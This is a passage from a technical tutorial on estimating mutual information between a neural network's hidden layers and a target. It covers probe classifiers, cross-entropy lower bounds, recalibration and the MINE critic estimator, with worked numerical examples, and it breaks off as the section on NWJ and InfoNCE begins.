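# Estimating Mutual Information at the Hidden Layers of Neural Networks with Probe Networks

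## What does it mean for a hidden layer to carry information about a target?

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, which serve as the input to the next layer. The layers between the network's input and its final output are its hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights until the final output suits some task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text, but it doesn't specify what the hidden layers' activations represent. To find out, researchers often pick one layer and one variable, such as the class of an image or a word's part of speech, and ask how much observing the activations would reduce uncertainty about that variable. Mutual information,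 a quantity from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, defines this reduction precisely and is measured in bits. Its exact value usually can't be computed for a real network, so researchers often estimate it by training a second network, called a probe, on the layer's activations.

Mutual information is defined between random variables, and in a trained network the randomness comes from the inputs. If the network is frozen, meaning its weights are held fixed, and no noise is deliberately injected, the same input $x$ always produces the same activation vector $h = f(x)$. But if $x$ is drawn at random from some distribution, such as a large collection of photographs, the input is a random variable $X$ and the activation vector is another, $H = f(X)$, called the representation. The target $Y$ is the variable of interest, in this example the photograph's class, and it varies together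 with $X$.

The information a layer carries about a target depends on the inputs as well as the network. If a layer separates dogs from cats perfectly but every input is a dog, its information about "dog or cat" is zero, because the observer has no uncertainty to reduce.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Suppose that $Y$ takes finitely many values $y$ with probabilities $p(y)$. Its entropy is

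$$H(Y)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{1}{p(y)}.$$

The term $\log 1/p(y)$ is the surprise of the outcome $y$, which is zero for a certainty and large for a rarity, so entropy is average surprise. Logarithms to base 2 give bits and natural logarithms give nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. (By an unlucky convention the letter $H$ does two jobs: alone it names the representation, and with a variable in brackets it means entropy.)

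*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example of a race between eight horses, four with winning chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the other four with 1/64 each. The entropy of the winner is 2 bits, compared with 3 bits if all eight horses were equally likely to win. Two bits per race is also the shortest average message length that can report a long run of winners, and a code achieves it by giving the favourites shorter codewords.

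Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains after one has seen the representation. For each activation vector $h$, take the entropy of the target's distribution given that vector, and then average over vectors:

$$H(Y\mid H)=\mathbb{E}_{h}\sum_y p(y\mid h)\log\frac{1}{p(y\mid h)}.$$

The mutual information between a hidden layer $H$ and a target $Y$ is $I(H;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid H)$, where $H(\cdot)$ denotes entropy. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022), a paper on probing, uses this definition for a continuous representation and a discrete attribute, and adds that $p(y\mid h)$ may be arbitrarily complex without affecting the value. A layer that encodes the label with a fixed, reversible cipher therefore carries exactly as much information about the label as a layer with one unit for each class.

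The same number has a second form, which rests on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions $p$ and $q$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It measures how badly $q$ describes data that come from $p$. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, illustrates it with an endless deck of cards. An observer believes the four suits are equally common, but someone has removed all the black cards. The divergence is then 0.69 nats, or one bit. If the observer's belief were right, a run of 100 red cards would have probability $2^{-100}$, about $10^{-30}$, so each card drawn adds one bit of evidence against the belief.

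Mutual information is the divergence between the true joint distribution of $H$ and $Y$ and the distribution they would have if they were independent: $I(H;Y)=D\big(p(h,y)\,\|\,p(h)\,p(y)\big)$. It is symmetric in the two variables, never negative, and zero only when they are fully independent. A correlation coefficient can be zero even when the variables depend on each other in a nonlinear way. The divergence form also works for continuous variables, with integrals in place of sums. Entropy carries over less well, because the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative and changes when the variable is rescaled. This is partly why Chodrow builds the theory on the divergence.

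A small case shows the size of the numbers. Let $Y$ be a fair binary label, and let a single binary unit agree with it 90% of the time, whichever value the label takes. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, pictures the same arrangement as a disk drive that flips one stored bit in ten. Before looking at the unit, an observer faces 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterwards the label matches the unit with probability 0.9, and what remains is

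$$0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9}+0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1}=0.137+0.332=0.469\ \text{bits}.$$

The mutual information between the unit and the label is $1-0.469=0.531$ bits, or 0.368 nats. The divergence form gives the same result. The two combinations in which the unit and label agree have probability 0.45 each, and the two in which they disagree have probability 0.05 each. If the unit and label were independent, all four would have probability 0.25, so the divergence is $0.9\log_2 1.8+0.1\log_2 0.2=0.531$ bits.

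A unit that predicts the label correctly 90% of the time therefore carries little more than half a bit of information about it, because the observer cannot tell which 10% of the predictions are wrong. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves Fano's inequality, which gives a lower bound on the error rate of any guess about $Y$ in terms of the remaining uncertainty. If 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain about a binary label, any rule for predicting it from the unit must be wrong at least 10% of the time.

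### Processing cannot add information

The label, the input and the representation form a chain, $Y \to X \to H$: the network computes $H$ from $X$ and has no other access to $Y$. The data processing inequality states that in such a chain $I(H;Y)\le I(X;Y)$. Tulsiani's proof takes one line:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X,H)\ \ge\ H(Y)-H(Y\mid H)=I(H;Y).$$

The second equality holds because $H$ is a function of $X$, so an observer who has $X$ learns nothing more from $H$. The inequality holds because taking $X$ away from the observer cannot reduce the uncertainty on average. Applying the theorem layer by layer shows that no layer in a plain stack holds more information about the target than the layer before it. This order is guaranteed only for the true values, and estimates can break it, as *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) points out.

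A layer loses no information about $Y$ if the function $f$ it applies is invertible. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* derives this by using the inequality twice. Going from $X$ to $f(X)$ cannot raise the information about $Y$, and neither can going back, so the two values must be equal. In the small case above, a unit that agrees with the label 10% of the time carries the same 0.531 bits as one that agrees 90% of the time, since swapping 0 and 1 turns one into the other. However, invertibility is not necessary. A layer may discard most of an image and still keep $I(H;Y)$ at its full value, provided that what it discards adds no information about the class beyond what the layer keeps.

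Language models generally lose little information about their input, even though many of their components map different vectors to the same result. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the standard transformer design that reads text from left to right, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. The result holds for randomly initialised weights after any finite amount of ordinary gradient training. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and covers the final layer. It extends to an earlier layer if one takes the vectors at all positions together.

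If the prompt determines $Y$, then so does the representation, so $H(Y\mid H)$ is zero and $I(H;Y)$ equals $H(Y)$ at every depth. The true value is then known before anyone measures it, and differences between layers in a probe's results must come from something other than differences in mutual information.

### Why counting fails

Mutual information is easy to estimate for the binary unit and the binary label. One collects a few thousand pairs, counts how often each of the four combinations occurs, and uses the frequencies in place of the probabilities in the formula. This method needs too many samples to work for a whole layer. A layer of $d$ binary units has $2^d$ possible activation vectors, about $10^{30}$ for $d=100$, and *Beyond Maximum Likelihood* (2014) reports that estimating an entropy by counting requires a number of samples on the order of the number of possible values.

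*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) tested the counting estimate on 1,000 random binary vectors of increasing length, where the true entropy is known and grows in proportion to the length. The estimate began to fall below the true value at only about 8 dimensions, then levelled off at $\log_2 1000$, just under 10 bits. It levelled off there because once every vector in the sample is different, each has frequency 1/1000, and the formula returns $\log_2 1000$ regardless of the true entropy.

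Activations in real networks are real-valued, which makes the problem worse. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and program code, compared the last-token vectors in some 5 billion pairs, and found no coincidences in any model or layer. Suppose we label each prompt in such a sample by tossing a fair coin. The true mutual information between activations and labels is zero. But each vector occurs only once, so within the sample it determines the label. The conditional entropy computed from counts is therefore zero, and the estimated mutual information is one bit. Counting thus cannot distinguish a layer that encodes the label perfectly from one that carries no information about it.

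The first of two possible ways around the problem is to sort each unit's activations into a few bins, so that vectors repeat. Several well-known studies of information in deep networks did this. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) warns that even mildly coarse bins can give inaccurate values, and attributes some of the changes in mutual information that those studies observed during training to estimation error.

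Measuring one unit at a time avoids the shortage of data but can miss the information altogether. In an example from Tulsiani's lecture, two units are independent fair bits, and the target is 1 exactly when they differ. Each unit alone has zero mutual information with the target, but the two together determine it, so mutual information has to be measured for the whole vector of units.

### The probe, and the errors of an estimate

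Counting cannot use one activation vector as evidence about another. If vectors close to $h$ mostly have the label "dog", a classifier can learn to predict "dog" at $h$ even if $h$ has never occurred before. We therefore freeze the network, record activations together with their targets, and train a probe to predict the target from the activations. The probe's performance on held-out examples shows how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the target, and a simple formula converts that performance into an estimate of $I(H;Y)$. On the coin-toss labels, a probe may memorise its training set, but it will do no better than chance on new prompts because the activations carry no information about those labels.

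The practice under this name goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Each of their probes was a linear classifier: it multiplies the activations $h$ by a matrix $W$, adds a vector $b$, and converts the result into class probabilities. They trained $W$ and $b$ and blocked any influence of that training on the network itself. Finding the best linear classifier is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. (They acknowledge a similar starting point in work by Montavon and colleagues from 2011, which also fitted linear classifiers to individual layers, after a nonlinear projection.)

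On ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, the probes' error rate was 99% at the raw input and 31% after the last block of layers. Aware of the data processing inequality, Alain and Bengio interpreted the fall in error as the classes becoming easier for a linear classifier to separate, not as a gain in information. They mostly reported error rates and did not convert them into bits. High dimension was again a problem, because the first layers of another classifier, Inception v3, have a few million activations each, enough for a probe to memorize its training data. Alain and Bengio therefore gave each probe a random selection of 1,000 activations.

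Any estimate made this way depends on the sample, and a different sample would have given a different number. Write $\hat I$ for the estimate. Its bias is the average error over all the samples one might have drawn, and its variance is the average squared distance of the estimate from its own mean:

$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}(\hat I)-I(H;Y),\qquad \text{variance}=\mathbb{E}\big(\hat I-\mathbb{E}(\hat I)\big)^2.$$

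The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. For a probe, the expectation is also over whatever is random in its training, such as its starting weights.

Repeated measurements reveal variance, because they disagree, but they can all share the same bias. Consider again the unit that matches a fair label 90% of the time, with the information estimated by putting the observed rate of agreement into the formula. In 100 pairs, the number of mismatches has mean 10 and standard deviation 3. An observed agreement of 87% gives 0.44 bits and one of 93% gives 0.63, so errors of this size are routine. With 10,000 pairs, the corresponding range is 0.52 to 0.54 bits. On the coin-toss labels, which illustrate bias, the counting estimate is almost exactly one bit in every sample, and a larger sample does not help as long as no vector repeats.

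## How does a classifier trained on a layer yield an estimate?

A probe for a discrete target takes an activation vector $h$ and returns a probability for each value of $Y$. Write $q(y\mid h)$ for these probabilities and $p(y\mid h)$ for the true ones, which are unknown. If the target of an example is $y$, the probe's loss on it is $\log 1/q(y\mid h)$, the surprise of the correct answer under the probe's probabilities. The expected loss is the probe's cross-entropy:

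$$\mathrm{CE}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{h,y}\log\frac{1}{q(y\mid h)}.$$

Training a classifier usually means minimising exactly this quantity, so the estimate needs little more than an ordinary classifier and one subtraction.

### From cross-entropy to a lower bound

The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid H)$ has the same form as the cross-entropy, with $p$ in place of $q$. Multiplying and dividing by $p(y\mid h)$ inside the logarithm separates the two:

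$$\mathrm{CE}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{h,y}\log\frac{1}{p(y\mid h)}+\mathbb{E}_{h,y}\log\frac{p(y\mid h)}{q(y\mid h)}=H(Y\mid H)+\mathbb{E}_h D\big(p(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid h)\big).$$

Since $I(H;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid H)$, it follows that

$$I(H;Y)=H(Y)-\mathrm{CE}(q)+\mathbb{E}_h D\big(p(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid h)\big).$$

This equation is exact for every probe, good or bad. The entropy and the cross-entropy can be estimated from data. The divergence can't, because it involves the unknown $p$, but it is never negative, and dropping it leaves a lower bound:

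$$I(H;Y)\ \ge\ H(Y)-\mathrm{CE}(q).$$

The bound comes from Barber and Agakov's *The IM Algorithm*, a 2003 paper on sending information through noisy channels. They wanted to design the encoder, so their algorithm alternates between improving the encoder and improving the decoder, each time holding the other fixed. In probing, the frozen network is the encoder, and only the decoder, the probe, is trained. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) derives the same bound for probes of language models and concludes that the best-performing probe gives the best estimate, whatever its size. Other researchers dispute that conclusion.

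The dropped divergence is the approximation gap. It is zero only if the probe's probabilities are correct at essentially every activation vector that occurs, so even a probe that always picks the right class can have a nonzero gap.

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the cross-entropy of the best predictor that ignores the activations, which always outputs the overall class frequencies. The estimate is therefore the drop in loss from giving a predictor access to the activations. Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier (2024) use this interpretation of $H(Y)$ in *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction* to measure how much a computer system's observable behaviour reveals about a secret.

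### The procedure

1. Run the frozen network on a sample of inputs and record the activations at the chosen layer, together with the targets.
2. Divide the examples into training, validation and test sets, keeping everything from one document, speaker or other source in the same set.
3. Train probes on the training set to minimise cross-entropy.
4. Choose the probe, its settings and the moment to stop training by the loss on the validation set.
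5. Compute the chosen probe's average loss on the test set.
6. Estimate $H(Y)$ from the frequencies of the labels.
7. Subtract the test loss from $H(Y)$.

Suppose the target has ten equally common classes, so that $H(Y)=\ln 10=2.303$ nats, and the probe's test loss is 0.50 nats. The layer then carries at least $2.303-0.50=1.80$ nats, or 2.60 bits, about the class. A loss of 0.50 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the probe gives the correct class is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%, compared with 10% from the class frequencies alone. The entropy and the loss must be in the same unit, and most machine-learning software reports loss in nats.

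Pimentel and colleagues followed these steps for parts of speech. Their representation was the vector that the language model BERT computes for a word in its sentence. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes with randomly chosen settings, kept the one with the lowest validation loss, and measured its loss on the test set. The 16 English tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits and the test loss was 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag, or 94% of the maximum. For Marathi, the lower bound was 2.41 of 3.17 bits, or 76%, but those probes were trained on only about 3,000 words, compared with 204,000 for English. The lower percentage may reflect worse probes rather than less information.

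The test examples must be new to the probe because the inequality applies to the expected loss over the true distribution. If a probe has memorised the coin-toss labels of its training prompts, its training loss is zero, and the subtraction would give one bit when the true value is zero. On new prompts its expected loss is at least one bit, whatever probabilities it outputs, so the expected estimate is zero or less. An estimate from a finite test set can still exceed the true value by chance.

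Splitting by source guards against a subtler leak. Sentences from one document share names, topic and style. If a document's sentences are in both the training and test sets, a probe can learn associations that hold only in that document, and its test loss will be lower than its loss on new documents. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which tests for information about the letters in words, grouped its data by word so that no query word appeared in both a probe's training and test sets. It also chose the best layer for each test group using only the other groups. Taking the highest test accuracy over layers instead would have inflated the results by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. That is small, but every choice made on test data biases the estimate upwards.

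Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to a much larger target in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, where they asked whether an image model represents which colour goes with which shape. They generated images with 18 objects each, drawn from 64 combinations of colour and shape. The target was the full list of combinations in an image. Because they generated the images, they could calculate the entropy by combinatorics rather than estimate it from label frequencies. It was 39.9 bits on the test set, whose images shared no object list with the training images. The probe predicted one object at a time, given the answers for the earlier ones, and the researchers added up the losses. A deep probe on the model's single summary vector reached a test loss of 20.6 bits, so the vector carries at least 19 bits, just under half the entropy. A different probe recovered 36.8 bits from the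 vectors for all the image's regions together.

### Why accuracy is not information

A probe can be accurate even when the layer carries no information about the class. If every input is a dog, for example, a probe that always answers "dog" is never wrong. $H(Y)$ and the loss are both zero, so the estimate is correctly zero. A milder version of the same problem occurs when one class is rare. If 95% of examples belong to one of two classes, a probe that ignores the activations and predicts the class frequencies is 95% accurate. Its loss equals the entropy, 0.29 bits, so the estimate is again zero.

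This example also shows why the loss alone does not measure information: the estimate also depends on the entropy of the classes. With ten balanced classes, whose entropy is 3.32 bits, the same loss of 0.29 bits would mean that the layer carries at least 3.03 bits. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) makes a related point about $R^2$, the share of a numerical target's variance that a probe explains. In one experiment, a probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, but the highest value any predictor could reach from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47.

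The shortcut is still in use. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, uses a probe's AUC as an approximation to mutual information. For two classes, the AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. It may well rank layers sensibly on a single dataset, but unlike mutual information, it does not depend on how common the classes are. When 1% of labels are positive, the label's entropy is only 0.08 bits, and a layer cannot carry more information about the label than that.

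Even with balanced classes, two layers can allow the same accuracy and carry different amounts of information. The binary unit that agrees with a fair label 90% of the time carries 0.531 bits. A three-state unit that shows the correct label in 80% of cases and is blank in the other 20% also allows 90% accuracy, since guesses on the blanks are right half the time. But this unit carries 0.8 bits, because an observer knows which predictions are guesses.

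These two units are the extreme cases. For a binary target and the best possible classifier, with error rate $e$, Gupta and colleagues quote two classical results which together say that

$$2e\ \le\ H(Y\mid H)\ \le\ e\log_2\frac{1}{e}+(1-e)\log_2\frac{1}{1-e}\quad\text{bits}.$$

Fano's inequality gives the upper limit on the label's conditional entropy given the activations, and a bound due to Hellman and Raviv gives the lower limit. At an error rate of $e=0.1$, the information about a binary label with equally likely classes lies between 0.531 and 0.8 bits. Gupta and colleagues show that using the midpoint as the estimate gives too high a value when the classes are unbalanced. If 30% of examples are positive and the activations carry no information, the best classifier always answers "negative" and errs 30% of the time. The limits on the information are then 0 and 0.28 bits, so the midpoint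 is 0.14 bits even though the true value is 0.

In practice the probe is rarely the best possible classifier, and then its accuracy restricts the estimate even less. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, derive limits for any probe with accuracy $a$ on $C$ classes. They assume that the probe never gives the correct class a probability below some floor $\epsilon$. When the probe is right, the correct class has the highest probability, which must exceed $1/C$ (barring ties). When it is wrong, some other class has a higher probability, so the correct class has less than 1/2. Putting these values into the loss gives

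$$H(Y)-a\log C+(1-a)\log\epsilon\ <\ \hat I\ <\ H(Y)-(1-a)\log 2.$$

For ten balanced classes, 90% accuracy and a floor of 0.001 on predicted probabilities, the estimate can be anywhere between −0.46 and 2.23 nats. Choi and colleagues call the relation between accuracy and the estimate loose, but add that accuracy often works well as a stand-in.

A probe that gives a higher estimate of mutual information can be less accurate. One experiment probed XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers, for which of 76 words a recording contained. It compared a linear classifier with the rest of the network, retrained for the task. At the earlier layers, the retrained network gave the higher estimate but had slightly lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that their linear probe made 37% fewer errors than always answering "absent", but recovered only 5.7 of the 39.9 bits of information, or 14%.

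### Overconfident probes and recalibration

The lower limit in the formula of Choi and colleagues can be negative because a wrong answer given with near-certainty adds a very large loss. The table shows how quickly this happens for the two-state unit. The probe always favours the label that the unit indicates, which is right 90% of the time, and only the probability it gives to that label varies. The last column replaces the loss on true labels with the entropy of the probe's own output.

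| Probability given to the favoured label | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) | Estimate (bits) | Estimate from the probe's own entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.677 | 0.323 | 0.919 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.989 |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 1.329 | −0.329 | 0.999 |

The unit carries 0.531 bits in every row. A negative estimate is still a valid lower bound, but it is useless because mutual information is never negative. Barber and Agakov also got negative bounds, and they note in the caption of one plot that they left out a few poor results for which the bound was negative.

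Neural networks drift into overconfidence when they pass over the same training data many times. Once a network separates the training examples well, it can reduce its training loss further just by making its probabilities more extreme. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use a known decomposition of the loss to isolate this effect. Let $Q$ be the vector of probabilities that the probe outputs, which is a random variable because $H$ is. Then

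$$\mathrm{CE}(q)=\text{calibration error}+H(Y\mid Q).$$

A probe is calibrated if, among all examples to which it gives the same probabilities, the frequency of each class equals its predicted probability. The calibration error is the expected divergence between the actual frequencies and the predicted probabilities. The remaining term, called the refinement error, is the uncertainty about the target left after seeing the probe's output.

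Applied to the estimate, this splits the approximation gap in two:

$$I(H;Y)-\big(H(Y)-\mathrm{CE}(q)\big)=\text{calibration error}+\big(I(H;Y)-I(Q;Y)\big).$$

The difference in brackets is the information lost between the activations and the probe's output. By the data processing inequality it can't be negative, and no adjustment of the output will recover it. The calibration error can be reduced after training. In the table, calibration error makes up the whole gap, because the unit's state can still be determined from the probe's output.

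The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which raises each of the probe's probabilities to the same positive power $\beta$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A value below 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the accuracy stays the same. In the last row of the table, $\beta=0.24$ turns 0.9999 back into 0.9 and raises the estimate from −0.329 to 0.531 bits. One chooses $\beta$ to minimise the loss on the validation set. The recalibrated probe is itself a probe fixed before testing, so the lower bound still holds. Fitting $\beta$ on the test set would break this guarantee, though overfitting would be slight with only one number to fit.

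Berta and colleagues also found that calibration error and refinement error tend to reach their minima at different points in training, so stopping at the lowest validation loss is a compromise between the two. They recommend applying temperature scaling after each pass through the data and keeping the version with the lowest validation loss after scaling. On three image datasets, this gave a lower test loss than the usual method of stopping first and scaling afterwards. For a probe, a lower test loss means a tighter bound. The method also helped on most of the tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples, while results on smaller ones were noisier.

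The table's last column shows the risk of using a formula that looks almost identical. *Diagnosing GNN Failure Modes with Layer-Wise Probe Entropy* (2026) measures the average entropy of a probe's own predictions in networks that process graphs. This measurement needs no labels once the probe exists, and the paper presents it as a diagnostic, not as an estimate of information. The formula that Gupta and colleagues print for their estimator subtracts the same kind of quantity from $H(Y)$. The average entropy agrees with the cross-entropy if the probe is calibrated, but is too small if the probe is overconfident. The resulting estimate can then exceed the true value, so it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

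In tests on synthetic data with known mutual information, recalibration often improved the estimates from one automated system for building classifiers. However, it sometimes made that system's estimates too high when there was little or no information to find. Recalibration by itself can't push the expected value of $H(Y)-\mathrm{CE}(q)$ above the truth, provided the loss uses the true labels of unseen examples.

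### Targets that are real numbers

For a continuous target, such as the position of an object in an image, the probe outputs a probability density $q(y\mid h)$ over possible values. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, give the bound in this form. With $h(Y)=\mathbb{E}\log 1/p(y)$ for the differential entropy, the continuous counterpart of $H(Y)$, it reads

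$$I(H;Y)\ \ge\ h(Y)-\mathbb{E}_{h,y}\log\frac{1}{q(y\mid h)}.$$

A common choice of density is a Gaussian whose mean depends on the activations, which Barber and Agakov also used. If its variance is held constant, minimising the loss is the same as minimising the squared error, so an ordinary regression probe supplies the mean and only the variance remains to be set. Suppose the target is Gaussian with variance 1, so its entropy is $h(Y)=\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e)=1.419$ nats. If the probe's errors have mean zero and variance 0.25, and its density has that variance, the loss is 0.726 nats. Subtracting the loss from the entropy shows that the layer carries at least 0.693 nats, or one bit, about the target.

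The loss can be interpreted only by comparing it with $h(Y)$, because a density depends on the unit of measurement. Recording positions in millimetres instead of metres divides every density by 1,000, which adds $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats to the loss. It adds the same amount to $h(Y)$, so the difference between them does not change.

Label frequencies usually give a good enough estimate of a discrete target's entropy, but the differential entropy of a continuous target is harder to estimate. Assuming the target is Gaussian can make the estimate too high, because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance. If the target is uniform with variance 1, its entropy is 1.242 nats, but the Gaussian assumption gives 1.419. The estimated information would then be 0.18 nats even for a probe that ignores the activations and always outputs the correct uniform density.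 Fitting a density $r(y)$ to the observed targets also gives an overestimate, since its expected loss is $h(Y)+D(p\,\|\,r)$, which is too high by the divergence. The excess may be negligible for a single number and many samples, but for a target with hundreds of dimensions it can be larger than the information being measured.

Poole and colleagues point out that one can still compare how much information two variables carry about the same target, since the target's unknown entropy is common to both. For two layers, the difference in estimated information is the difference in loss. But the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound, and it can have the wrong sign. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's vector should determine the word, and therefore its fastText vector, so BERT's vector can't carry less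 information about the part of speech than fastText's. Yet for Basque the loss was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.29 with fastText, because the probe on BERT's vectors had the larger approximation gap.

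## How is the estimate made when the target is continuous or has very many values?

A probe's estimate requires the target's entropy and a model that assigns a probability to every value the target can take. Both are hard to obtain when the target is a whole image, a sentence or another network's activation vector. But the divergence form of mutual information requires only the ratio $p(h,y)/p(h)p(y)$. This ratio is large when $h$ and $y$ occur together more often than they would under random pairing, and a network can learn it from examples without learning either distribution. *Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures* (2026) gives the intuition that a classifier can reliably tell true pairs from shuffled ones if the information is high.

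If such a classifier sees equal numbers of true and shuffled pairs, Bayes' rule implies that the best possible one gives each pair odds of $p(h,y)/(p(h)p(y))$ to one of being true. Its average log-odds on true pairs is therefore the mutual information. For the binary unit that agrees with a fair label 90% of the time, the odds are 1.8 for a pair that agrees and 0.2 for one that disagrees, so the average is 0.368 nats, as before.

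A trained network only approximates these odds, and its average log-odds can be too high as well as too low. If it doubles every log-odds, the average doubles to 0.736 nats, more than the label's entropy of 0.693 nats. The estimate therefore needs a term that penalises exaggerated log-odds.

### The Donsker-Varadhan bound

A critic is a network that takes a pair and outputs a single number, $T(h,y)$. An inequality due to the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan holds for every critic for which the two averages are finite:

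$$I(H;Y)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{p(h,y)}\,T(h,y)-\log \mathbb{E}_{p(h)p(y)}\,e^{T(h,y)}.$$

The first average is over true pairs and the second over independent ones. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *MINE*, give a short proof. Write $Z$ for the second average, and use the critic to reweight the distribution of independent pairs:

$$g(h,y)=\frac{p(h)\,p(y)\,e^{T(h,y)}}{Z}.$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $T-\log Z=\log\big(g/p(h)p(y)\big)$, so the difference between the two sides of the inequality is

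$$I(H;Y)-\big(\mathbb{E}_{p(h,y)}T-\log Z\big)=\mathbb{E}_{p(h,y)}\log\frac{p(h,y)}{g(h,y)}=D(p\,\|\,g)\ \ge\ 0.$$

The two sides are equal when $g$ is the true joint distribution, meaning $T$ is the log ratio plus any constant. The constant cancels because it raises both terms by the same amount. For the network that doubled every log-odds, $Z=0.5\times 3.24+0.5\times 0.04=1.64$. Its logarithm is 0.495, so the bound is $0.736-0.495=0.241$ nats, below the true 0.368.

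### The MINE algorithm

Belghazi and colleagues turned the inequality into an estimator, Mutual Information Neural Estimation (MINE), by training the critic to maximise its right-hand side. For a frozen layer, the steps are as follows.

1. Draw a batch of $K$ examples and record their activations and targets, $(h_1,y_1),\dots,(h_K,y_K)$.
2. Shuffle the targets within the batch, leaving the activations in place, to get $K$ new pairs.
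3. Run the critic on the true pairs and on the shuffled ones.
4. Average $T$ over the true pairs, and subtract the logarithm of the average of $e^T$ over the shuffled pairs.
5. Change the critic's weights in the direction that raises this value.
6. Repeat with new batches until the value stops rising, then compute it once more on held-out examples.

Shuffling works because $h_i$ depends only on example $i$ and $y_j$ only on example $j$. If the examples are drawn independently, $h_i$ and $y_j$ are independent whenever $i\ne j$, and each keeps its marginal distribution. A batch taken from a single document violates this independence, because the hidden state and target in a shuffled pair still share a topic.

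In a batch of $K$ pairs, an ordinary random permutation leaves one target in its original place on average, so on average $1/K$ of the "independent" pairs are true ones. The ratio the critic is learning therefore can't exceed $K$, and the bound can't exceed $\log K$. *InfoBridge* (Kholkin, Butakov and colleagues, 2025), whose estimator also needs shuffled pairs, reports that ordinary permutation works well in practice but may introduce correlations. The alternatives it mentions are a derangement, which moves every target, and fresh draws from the target's distribution.

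The choice of pairing can affect the scores more than the critic's random starting weights do. Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026), in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, trained MINE critics on frozen layers of ESM-2, a protein language model, to measure information about how mutations interact. When they changed only the pairing scheme used for evaluation, the same trained critics gave scores that were 0.30 to 0.35 higher on average. Scores from critics retrained with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.15.

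### Why MINE's value is not a guaranteed lower bound

The inequality holds for the exact average of $e^T$, but MINE uses the average over a finite number of shuffled pairs. Because the logarithm is concave, it falls more for an underestimate of the average than it rises for an equal overestimate. The logarithm of the sample average is therefore too low on average, so MINE subtracts too little. With the correct critic for the binary unit and a single shuffled pair, the expected estimate is 0.879 nats, more than twice the true value. With 128 shuffled pairs, it exceeds the true value by only about 0.003 nats.

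An imperfect critic lowers the estimate and a finite sample raises it, and either error can be larger. Poole and colleagues conclude that a MINE estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

The excess can be very large when the information is high. Suppose the target takes a million equally likely values and the layer determines it exactly, so that the true information is $\ln 10^6=13.8$ nats. Suppose also that the critic outputs 30 for a matching pair and 0 for any other. An independent pair matches only once in a million, but then $e^T$ is about $10^{13}$. The exact average of $e^T$ over independent pairs is therefore about 10.7 million, its logarithm is 16.2, and the bound is correctly $30-16.2=13.8$ nats. But only about one in 7,800 batches of 128 independent pairs contains a match. In all the others, the sample average is exactly 1, its logarithm is 0, and MINE returns 30 nats. If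 the critic output 300 for a match, MINE would return 300 nats, so training on such batches pushes the critic's scores for matching pairs ever higher.

In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) identify this as the method's general weakness. Events too rare to appear in the sample can dominate the average of an exponential. Belghazi and colleagues had published a theorem that a moderate number of samples is enough for an accurate estimate. McAllester and Stratos found an error in its proof, which applied a standard inequality for bounded variables to $e^T$ as if $e^T$ had the same range as $T$. After the correction, the required number of samples grows exponentially with the largest score the critic can output.

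### NWJ, InfoNCE and SMILE

Three later or rival estimators keep the critic and change how the shuffled pairs enter. The first removes the logarithm. For any positive number $a$,

$$\log Z\ \le\ \frac{Z}{a}+\log a-1,$$

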